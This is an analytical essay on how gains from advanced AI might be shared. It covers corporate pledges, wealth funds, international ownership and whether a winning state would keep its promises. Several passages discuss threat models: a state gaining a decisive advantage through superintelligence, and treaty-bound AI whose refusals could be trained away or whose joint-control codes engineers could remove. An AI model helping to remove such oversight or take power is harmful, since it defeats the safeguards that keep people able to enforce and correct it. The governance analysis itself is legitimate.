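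Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, instead commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. A month later, Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). At that valuation, 5% is worth $75 billion.

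How fast the fund's stake could grow depends on how Anthropic counts the steps. If the company's value reaches ten times the baseline and each step is 50% above the last, there are five full steps, and the fund could hold 15% of the company. If each step instead adds half of the original baseline, there are 18 steps, and the fund could hold 41%. In either case, the board can decline to add anything.

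The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it can move between different kinds of giving. Anthropic says these could include large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations", such as help for workers who lose out to AI. The fund may not use its shares for lobbying or political donations in any country.

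This flexibility leaves many decisions to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) points out that when Anthropic announced the fund, it had not disclosed who would oversee it or who would receive the money. The plan neither rules out nor guarantees payments abroad. Together with earlier pledges, it would commit roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public benefit, which is a lot by the standards of corporate giving. Other shareholders would bear the cost, because they would own a smaller part of the company.

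### A public stake of one half

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies in the United States. The companies would pay in shares, which the government would put in a fund. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at the valuations of the time, according to his office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

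The tax would cover more than the handful of frontier developers. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* reports that it would apply to companies with $200 million in annual AI sales, including those that run data centers or make advanced robots. A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI work, so that the public got half of only that part. It would have 90 days to do so, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

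Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They could use the fund's votes to block company decisions they thought would hurt Americans. At first, a 5% annual dividend could pay every American a little over $1,000. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would have put in no money, but the dividend would shrink as the shares lost value.

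Half the votes in every leading American AI company would be a powerful tool for safety, because the commissioners could use them to press the companies to slow down together. Sanders says that the public must be able to slow AI down. But a president who wanted control of AI for other reasons would also value these votes, and a bipartisan list of nominees is a weak safeguard. Voters who had come to rely on the dividend of $1,000 a year might also oppose a halt on superintelligence, because it might wipe out much of the fund's value.

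The bill had no cosponsors in June, but the general idea has support in both parties. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump had also proposed a government stake in AI companies, without saying how large it would be. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favored a wealth fund. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children.

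AI companies may welcome a public stake. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want one as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. A government that owns part of a company could lose money by regulating it strictly, so the stake could protect the company even if it looks like a concession.

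### How much control comes with the money

Two schemes can pay people the same amount and leave them with very different amounts of power. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals by how much control they give people over the capital (the companies, machines and buildings) that would produce most income after artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI able to do almost any human job. Their ranking runs from least control to most:

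1. **Philanthropy.** Owners give money away because they choose to.
2. **Universal basic income.** The government taxes the owners and pays everyone cash. People influence the capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate it.
3. **Sovereign wealth funds.** The government owns shares, so it can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad.
4. **Universal basic capital.** People own the shares themselves and can vote them without the government's help.
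5. **Basic capital with kill switches.** People also get a physical device that can shut down some of the machines they own.

Anthropic's fund and the Windfall Clause are both close to philanthropy, though a court might enforce the Windfall Clause. Sanders's bill would create a sovereign wealth fund that pays a cash dividend, as Alaska's oil fund does. Bessent's idea is a form of basic capital.

The case for demanding control as well as cash draws on history. Trammell and Ho suggest that democracy and the welfare state may have spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed workers, who could strike. If machines do all the work, nobody can strike, and a government might eventually stop paying people it doesn't need. A kill switch would give people something like the power to strike, because they could turn off machines instead of withholding their labor. Trammell and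 Ho admit that the idea can sound cartoonish and that fitting such devices to critical infrastructure would be immensely risky if done badly.

They also think the fear may be too fatalistic. Every rich country already supports many people whose work it doesn't depend on, above all the elderly. This is reassuring for people in those countries. But the elderly vote and are the parents of younger citizens. A Malawian who relied on a basic income from Washington would have neither advantage, so the case for owning assets is stronger for foreigners than for citizens.

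Governments would also have to choose how fast to spend. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect taxes on what people buy to become a main source of revenue as AI displaces workers. Later, when autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources, governments may have to tax those systems. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, because taking too much early on leaves less to grow. The best tax rate depends on how impatient people are.

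The same trade-off applies to a wealth fund. Suppose the $7 trillion fund's shares grow by 20% a year before payments. Paying out 15% a year would give each American about $3,090 at the start, three times what a 5% payout would give. After ten years, either rate would give each American about $3,800 a year, but the fund paying out 5% would be three times as large. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within those ten years should prefer the 15% payout.

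### Americans and everyone else

Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity". But the dividend in his bill would go to Americans. There are 340 million Americans and 8 billion people in the world, so an equal share for each American would be nearly 24 times as large as if the same money were divided among everyone.

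| Sum | For each American | For each person in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first 5%, paid out once ($75 billion) | $221 | $9 |
| Windfall payment on $2 trillion of profit ($209 billion a year) | $615 | $26 |
| 5% dividend from Sanders's fund ($350 billion a year) | $1,029 | $44 |
| Sanders's whole fund, paid out once ($7 trillion) | $20,588 | $875 |

For someone who lives on $3 a day, $44 is about two weeks' income. That is worth having, but it is far less than the $101,000 that would compensate each survivor for a 1% risk of extinction. A payment that large would have to come from future growth, and people outside the United States would need a claim on that growth.

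National funds don't give foreigners a share of the gains, and might even leave some of them worse off. Norway's wealth fund holds shares in thousands of companies, including large American technology firms, and pays for public services in Norway. If the United States took half the stock of its AI companies, it would take half of Norway's stake too and pay the dividends to Americans. An American fund would also own nothing in China, whose government could set up a fund for its own citizens. If both countries set up funds, about four-fifths of humanity would still receive nothing from either.

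### Arrangements among states

Governments that want to include the rest of the world in the gains could collect money and give it out, open the AI companies to foreign owners, or own a company together.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who receives | Who decides | What other countries get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global fund | AI companies or their governments | Everyone, or the poorest | The fund's members | Payments without having to invest |
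| Open Global Investment | Investors | Shareholders | Company boards, under the home country's laws | Whatever shares they can afford |
| Intelsat model | Member states or their companies | Members, according to their stakes | Members, by weighted votes | The chance to join or buy the service |

A global fund does the most for people who have nothing to invest. Paying everyone in the world $100 a year would cost $800 billion, nearly four times what rich countries spent on development aid in 2024. If the fund paid only the 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, the same sum would give each of them $1,000 a year and roughly double the income of many. Equal payments make more sense if the fund is meant to compensate people for a shared risk, while a fund based on a human right to basic needs would have more reason to pay the poorest.

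The members would also have to decide how to divide votes. One vote per country would give Tuvalu as much say as India. Votes by population would give India and China more than a third of the votes, while votes by contribution would put the United States in charge. Equal numbers of seats for rich and poor countries, as in the Montreal Protocol's fund, would avoid these problems, but that fund handles far smaller sums. Dennis and colleagues want low- and middle-income countries to take part in decisions about AI generally, and suggest the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as one place to work out how to share the gains.

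A global fund is less useful for discouraging a race between two powers. Suppose that in the two-state game with a 30% chance of disaster, the winner had to pay 40 of its 100 into a fund that treated every person equally. Racing alone would then be worth about 43 to the United States and 47 to China, which gets more back because it has more people. Both would get 50 if neither raced, so neither would race if it expected the other to hold back. But each would still race if it expected the other to, whereas a direct payment of 29 to the rival was enough to prevent that. As intended, four-fifths of the fund's money goes to people outside the two countries, so the rival receives little of what the winner pays.

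Bostrom's 2025 proposal, *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, would change much less about how companies work. Private firms would develop AGI under their home government's laws, and people, companies and governments anywhere could buy shares. Investors would get dividends and shareholders' ordinary legal rights. Nobody would have to design a new international body or persuade a parliament to send money abroad.

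Part of this already exists. Anthropic's price of $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, or just over two for every person alive. But one share would cost someone on $3 a day about four weeks' income. Governments could invest for their citizens, and some could afford a lot. Azerbaijan's oil fund held about $60 billion at the end of 2024, enough to buy 4% of Anthropic. Countries without oil or savings would own almost nothing unless somebody gave them shares, and the people who own the most today would probably gain the most.

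Taxes could correct some of that. According to a passage in the LessWrong discussion of *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, the model is compatible with an extra 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, and with higher taxes well short of 100%. Near-total taxation would amount to confiscation, and foreigners who expected it would have no reason to invest. A one-time levy of half the stock might also deter them. Taxes normally go to the government that collects them, so a tax on AI fortunes in California wouldn't help a country that couldn't afford the shares unless the US government chose to share some of the revenue.

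Open investment is better suited to rivals. If American investors owned a third of China's leading AI company and Chinese investors owned a third of America's, the losing side would still get half as much as the winning side. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a share that large removes the risk of disaster in a race between two teams if neither knows who is ahead, and reduces it if both do. Applying that result here assumes that the two sides care only about money, but neither government behaves that way, and both restrict foreign investment in sensitive technology. A third of the shares would also bring a third of the votes, unless the companies sold foreigners non-voting shares.

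Joint ownership would deal with control more openly. Governments set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites for the whole world. The American member, a private company called Comsat, started out owning about 61% and managed the system. Under permanent rules that took effect in 1973, each member's stake depended on how much it used the satellites, with a minimum of 0.05%. Members contributed capital, received returns and voted on the board in proportion to their stakes, but no member could cast more than 40% of the board's votes.

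A joint AI project could copy these rules. If stakes followed the location of computing power, the United States would hold about 72% and China 10%, but the cap would limit the American vote to 40%. The United States would keep most of the money but lose its voting majority. That might appeal to allies, who could together outvote it, though China seems unlikely to accept a tenth. Small countries could join, but a minimum stake in a $1 trillion project would cost $500 million, around a twentieth of Malawi's annual output. Poor countries gained from Intelsat mainly as customers, because they could make international calls without launching a satellite. A jointly owned AI could serve them in the same way, and the members could sell its services while keeping its weights secure.

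Intelsat's members did not need the Soviet Union to join, because two satellite systems could operate side by side without endangering anyone. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival organization, Intersputnik, in 1971. A joint project to build superintelligence, by contrast, would need China either to join or to stop developing superintelligence itself, and a 10% stake is unlikely to persuade it to do either.

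## Whether promises to share would be kept

Every scheme for dividing the gains from AI depends on the winner continuing to share them, or to abide by other people's votes, once it has the power to stop. The commitment problem is that a promise is hard to believe when its maker will later have both reason and power to break it. A company's pledge to share its profits has this problem too, but a government's pledge to share half its future gains is harder to enforce because no higher authority can hold the government to it.

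### Why a rising power can't reassure its rival

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree on who would win should be able to settle for the same result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) explains why governments sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that they bluff about their strength. Another is that a government about to become stronger can't guarantee how it will behave afterwards.

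Suppose two states divide an income of 100 a year, and each cares about next year 90% as much as this year. If the income continues forever, it is worth 1,000 today. The states are equally strong now, but from next year one of them will have a 90% chance of winning a war. The winner takes all the income, and fighting costs the weaker state 100.

1. Next year, a war would be worth nothing to the weaker state (10% of 1,000, minus 100). The stronger state can therefore keep the whole income without provoking one.
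2. The stronger state could try to calm its rival by giving it everything this year, but that is only 100.
3. A war now is worth 400 to the weaker state (50% of 1,000, minus 100), so it attacks.

An even split every year would be worth 500 to each, which is better than war for both. They can't have it, because nobody can make the stronger state go on paying. Provided that a war next year would be worth zero or more to the weaker state, it attacks now if

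δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight on next year, and c is what war costs the weaker state, in years of the whole income. With the numbers above, a rise from 50% to 57% is already enough. If war is so costly that fighting next year would be worth less than zero, the formula no longer applies. The weaker state then expects nothing from next year on, and simply compares a war now with the 100 it is offered. In the example, it would accept the 100 if war cost it more than 400, which is one reason to think nuclear weapons would discourage an attack. Sabotaging a data center is much cheaper than a war.

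In Fearon's example, neither state is greedy or mistaken. The weaker state "fears the peace it will have to accept", even though it doesn't expect an invasion. Before the First World War, Russian leaders might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that they would not push too hard in the Balkans. But once the Russian army had grown, Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy, so the promise was not worth offering. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but not that it caused the war by itself.

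### After somebody has won

Superintelligence could shift power further and faster than the Russian army did. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's argument, estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone built superintelligence. Other countries could not then punish it for breaking a treaty. The post adds that they might gladly let a rival build superintelligence if the rival could guarantee that it would share the abundance.

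*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could give such a guarantee. Ordinary gestures don't help much, because an aggressive government would also make an expensive show of goodwill if that kept its rivals from attacking until it was ready. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Leaders are also replaced, and holding power may change them. If each new leader had a 2% chance of breaking the promise, the chance that at least one of the next 25 would do so is about 40%.

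The risk that the winner will break its promises weakens both the plan to divide the gains later and the plan to agree on shares first. Under the first plan, a leading coalition that means to share after it wins is asking everyone else to wait until they have nothing left to bargain with. Under the second, a signed promise is clearer than a vague intention, but a state that can ignore a vague intention can also ignore a signed promise. A halt on superintelligence depends less on trust in the winner, since nobody wins while it lasts and each side can start racing again if the other cheats, but the problem returns when the halt ends.

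Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the outcome is uncertain. They doubt that a decisive advantage is certain or even possible, because the leader would have to make itself nearly immune to nuclear retaliation. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that the United States will gain such an advantage, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to destroy Chinese independence. Together, these put the risk to China's independence at 20%. A safeguard that cut the 40% to 10% would lower the overall risk to 5%, which might be too low for China to risk a war over. The safeguard may only need to last until China catches up.

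### Promises by companies

A government can make a company keep its promise by enforcing contracts in court. It can also override the promise by taxing the money first, banning payments abroad, or seizing the company. Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and they leave open how a US National Project would bring in other AI projects. A person in Malawi who holds a company's pledge therefore depends on both the company and the US government.

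Courts might not enforce a promise to share money that doesn't exist yet. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that in most common-law countries people generally can't sign away income from a contract that nobody has made yet. A company that wants its pledge to hold would do better to transfer shares now than to promise part of a future windfall.

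OpenAI has already changed the terms of a promise to share its gains. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped what investors could earn (OpenAI 2019). The first investors could get back at most 100 times their money, and any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. If OpenAI succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. It wrote that it might "update our implementation as the world changes."

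Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that these were down to single digits. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes a 2025 letter in which Altman announced a move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". The caps ended that October. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

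The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does fairly well and much worse if it does spectacularly well. Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion (an invented figure), and that the nonprofit received nothing until investors had reached them:

| Total returns | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
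| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the caps once returns pass about 1.35 times the caps' total. The table leaves out a warrant that will give the Foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant would narrow the gap, but OpenAI describes the extra shares only as "significant".

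Altman's reason for removing the caps was that they made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". But if competition kept profits down, generous caps would have cost investors little, and they would still have mattered if one company came to dominate. A better argument for removing the caps is that they were too low. A commenter on *Four Predictions* calculated that the first investors would already have reached their limit as OpenAI's valuation rose from $3 billion or less in 2019 to $300 billion. The same comment cites a 2023 report in The Economist that OpenAI had changed its rules to let the cap rise. The old structure also seemed to make investors nervous, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, and OpenAI needed their money.

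OpenAI had reserved the right to change its structure, so dropping its profit caps hardly broke a contract. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still appoints the company's board. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, fairly points out in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now has access to large resources before AGI arrives. The attorneys general of California and Delaware discussed the restructuring with OpenAI for nearly a year, and it went ahead without the caps. The rest of humanity, which stood to gain most from the caps, had no contract or vote. Ordinary pressure to raise money was enough to make OpenAI drop them when it was nowhere near all-powerful.

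### Handing something over in advance

States have no higher authority to enforce their promises, so they need another way to make them believable. The simplest is to transfer assets before anyone knows who will win the AI race. Fearon notes that when European powers gained territory, they sometimes let their rivals gain some too, so that the rivals had less reason to attack. American and Chinese investors could similarly swap shares in their countries' AI companies.

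For this to work, the assets have to stay valuable after superintelligence arrives and stay where the winner can't take them back. A deposit of money would matter less as the winner's economy grew. If a country with an output of $30 trillion a year deposited $3 trillion with a neutral party, it would be risking a tenth of a year's output. After its economy had grown fiftyfold, the same deposit would be worth 0.2% of a year's output. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't multiply, such as historical treasures. But a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to recover a treasure such as the Declaration of Independence.

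The neutral party would also have to return the deposit at some point, and an aggressive government could wait until then. Or it could try to take the deposit by force sooner, but it would have to attack its rival and the neutral party at the same time.

A transfer of something that creates power, such as advanced chips, is harder to go back on, but the recipient could use it to race. The recipient may also demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad. Finnish leaders feared that he would use the islands to press for further concessions, and the two countries went to war.

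### Chips on foreign soil

Patell and Guest's most practical idea is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If the United States broke its promise to share, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike a cash deposit, the chips could stay there indefinitely, because the United States could keep using them.

The United States would have to put a very large share of its chips abroad. If it moved a third of them, it would still have 48% of the world's AI computing power at home, nearly five times China's 10%. It would have to move about 86% to come down to China's level. The host country would also need to notice a betrayal and act before American forces or hackers could stop it, and the United States would have to be unable to build replacements in secret. Even then, a superintelligence that had already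 designed new weapons might no longer need the chips.

The host country would pose a new danger, because it could threaten to shut down its data centers over a trade dispute, or copy the models running in them. Spies would have more buildings to break into, and a rival planning an attack would have an obvious target outside American territory. Dividing the chips among several hosts would reduce any one country's leverage, but would add places where somebody could steal a dangerous model.

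### Running the system together

If the United States and China controlled a superintelligence jointly from the start, neither would have to trust the other to share it later. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes that they build one "consensus" superintelligence aimed at the good, and argues that this would solve the enforcement problem. Forethought discusses a related idea, a joint, AI-run military force that would enforce the deal against either country.

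Joint control only works if neither partner can run the system alone. If both governments had to enter a code before the system would obey an important order, American engineers with a copy of the weights could remove that requirement. Both sides would therefore have to guard every copy and watch each other's engineers. They would also have to solve alignment and agree on the system's instructions before they switched it on. MacAskill's coalition of democracies would have to do the same, but its members would start out trusting one another more.

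Forethought acknowledges that taking control of a powerful enforcer has always been "the highest-stakes game in town". It hopes that jointly designed AI would be hard to tamper with and easy to check, but nobody has yet shown that it would be. If the only superintelligence had a flaw, no other system could correct it. Even if the joint project worked perfectly, the United States and China could use it to keep their promises to each other while breaking their promises to everyone else.

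### Staying dependent on each other

Two countries could instead grow at the same pace, with each ready to retaliate if the other pulled ahead. Forethought gives three conditions for this to work: each can see how strong the other is, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. Superintelligence threatens the second condition most. Fearon compares a situation where one breach is decisive to two gunslingers who prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Dealing with each other every day doesn't help them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

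Governments can arrange for a breach not to give either side a decisive advantage. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each remained vulnerable to the other's missiles. The equivalent for AI would be for each country to leave its data centers open to attack by the other. But terrorists could then attack them too, and a general who misread an alarm could attack them by mistake.

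A gentler version would copy the European Union, whose members gradually combined their trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war unthinkable. The United States and China already depend on each other's chips and minerals to some extent. But AI might invent substitutes for the minerals or design factories that need no foreign parts, and a country that no longer needed the other would lose this reason to keep its promise.

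A deal on AI could cover only 20 years, which may seem easier to keep than a longer one. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly provided for a review after 30 years. Forethought points out, however, that both countries might then race to be stronger when they renegotiated.

### AI that refuses to break the deal

*Law-Following AI 3* observes that states and companies can act only through agents. Today, an order to break a treaty has to pass through officials who might refuse it or tell a newspaper, but an obedient AI would carry it out. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that obey their government except when an order would violate a chosen treaty. If such an AI ran the payments to other countries and refused every order to stop them, the promise to share could survive a change of president.

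Developers would need to make an AI reliably refuse to help break the treaty, which they can't do yet, and stop anyone with access to the weights from cheaply training the refusal away. Foreign inspectors would have to confirm both and check that the government wasn't hiding another powerful AI. The AI would also have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same restriction. Patell and Guest add that even an AI that refused as intended might invent something that soldiers could use to break the treaty without its help.

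Timing is also a problem. Governments could build a promise to share into a superintelligence only after they had learned to align one, and by then they might know who was going to win. They would need to agree on the promise before that, and the likely winner would still have to install it.

An AI that nobody can order to break a treaty is also hard to correct, so people might be stuck with a treaty that turned out to be unjust or to contain a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". A government could use the same technology to make credible either a promise to pay its neighbors or a threat to bomb them unless they paid.

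Automatic punishment has similar problems. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to American military data centers if the United States strikes first. An enemy could trigger it with fake evidence of a strike and leave the country defenseless. Patell and Guest's closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. European governments used the procedure in 2025 and the sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China rejected the result. Governments still had to decide whether to apply the sanctions.

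### When there is plenty for everyone

A more optimistic view, which has some merit, is that none of these mechanisms is necessary because a winner with almost unlimited wealth would lose so little by sharing. In Forethought's example, the winner of a race would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, but each had promised the other 5,000 if it won. If the winner values resources by their logarithm, a 7.5% chance that breaking the promise would leave it with 1 unit is enough to deter it. If it had promised only 5% of the total, a 0.6% chance would be enough. A winner that values every unit equally would need to face a 50% chance in the first case and 5% in the second.

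A truly dominant state might not face even these small risks. It might pay anyway, out of decency or because it would rather be admired than feared. The ethical argument that a tiny fraction of the gains could give everyone a good life relies on the same goodwill, and the recipients would have no remedy if the state lost it.

Some of the things governments fight over also can't be made abundant. If the American and Chinese armed forces both became 100 times stronger, neither country would be safer from the other. Only one country can be the most powerful, and only one government can control Taiwan. Rivals could in theory take turns with something they can't divide, but Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. For example, a state that controlled a superintelligence alone for the first ten years might refuse to hand it over for the next ten.

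Money can also buy power. China could spend a generous share of the gains on weapons, so an American government might cut the payments once they began to affect the balance of power. A promise of $1,000 a year to each person in Malawi is much more likely to be kept, since it would cost a rich winner almost nothing and threaten nobody. Beijing would most want a promise that China will remain America's equal, but the United States would have a new reason to break that promise every year.
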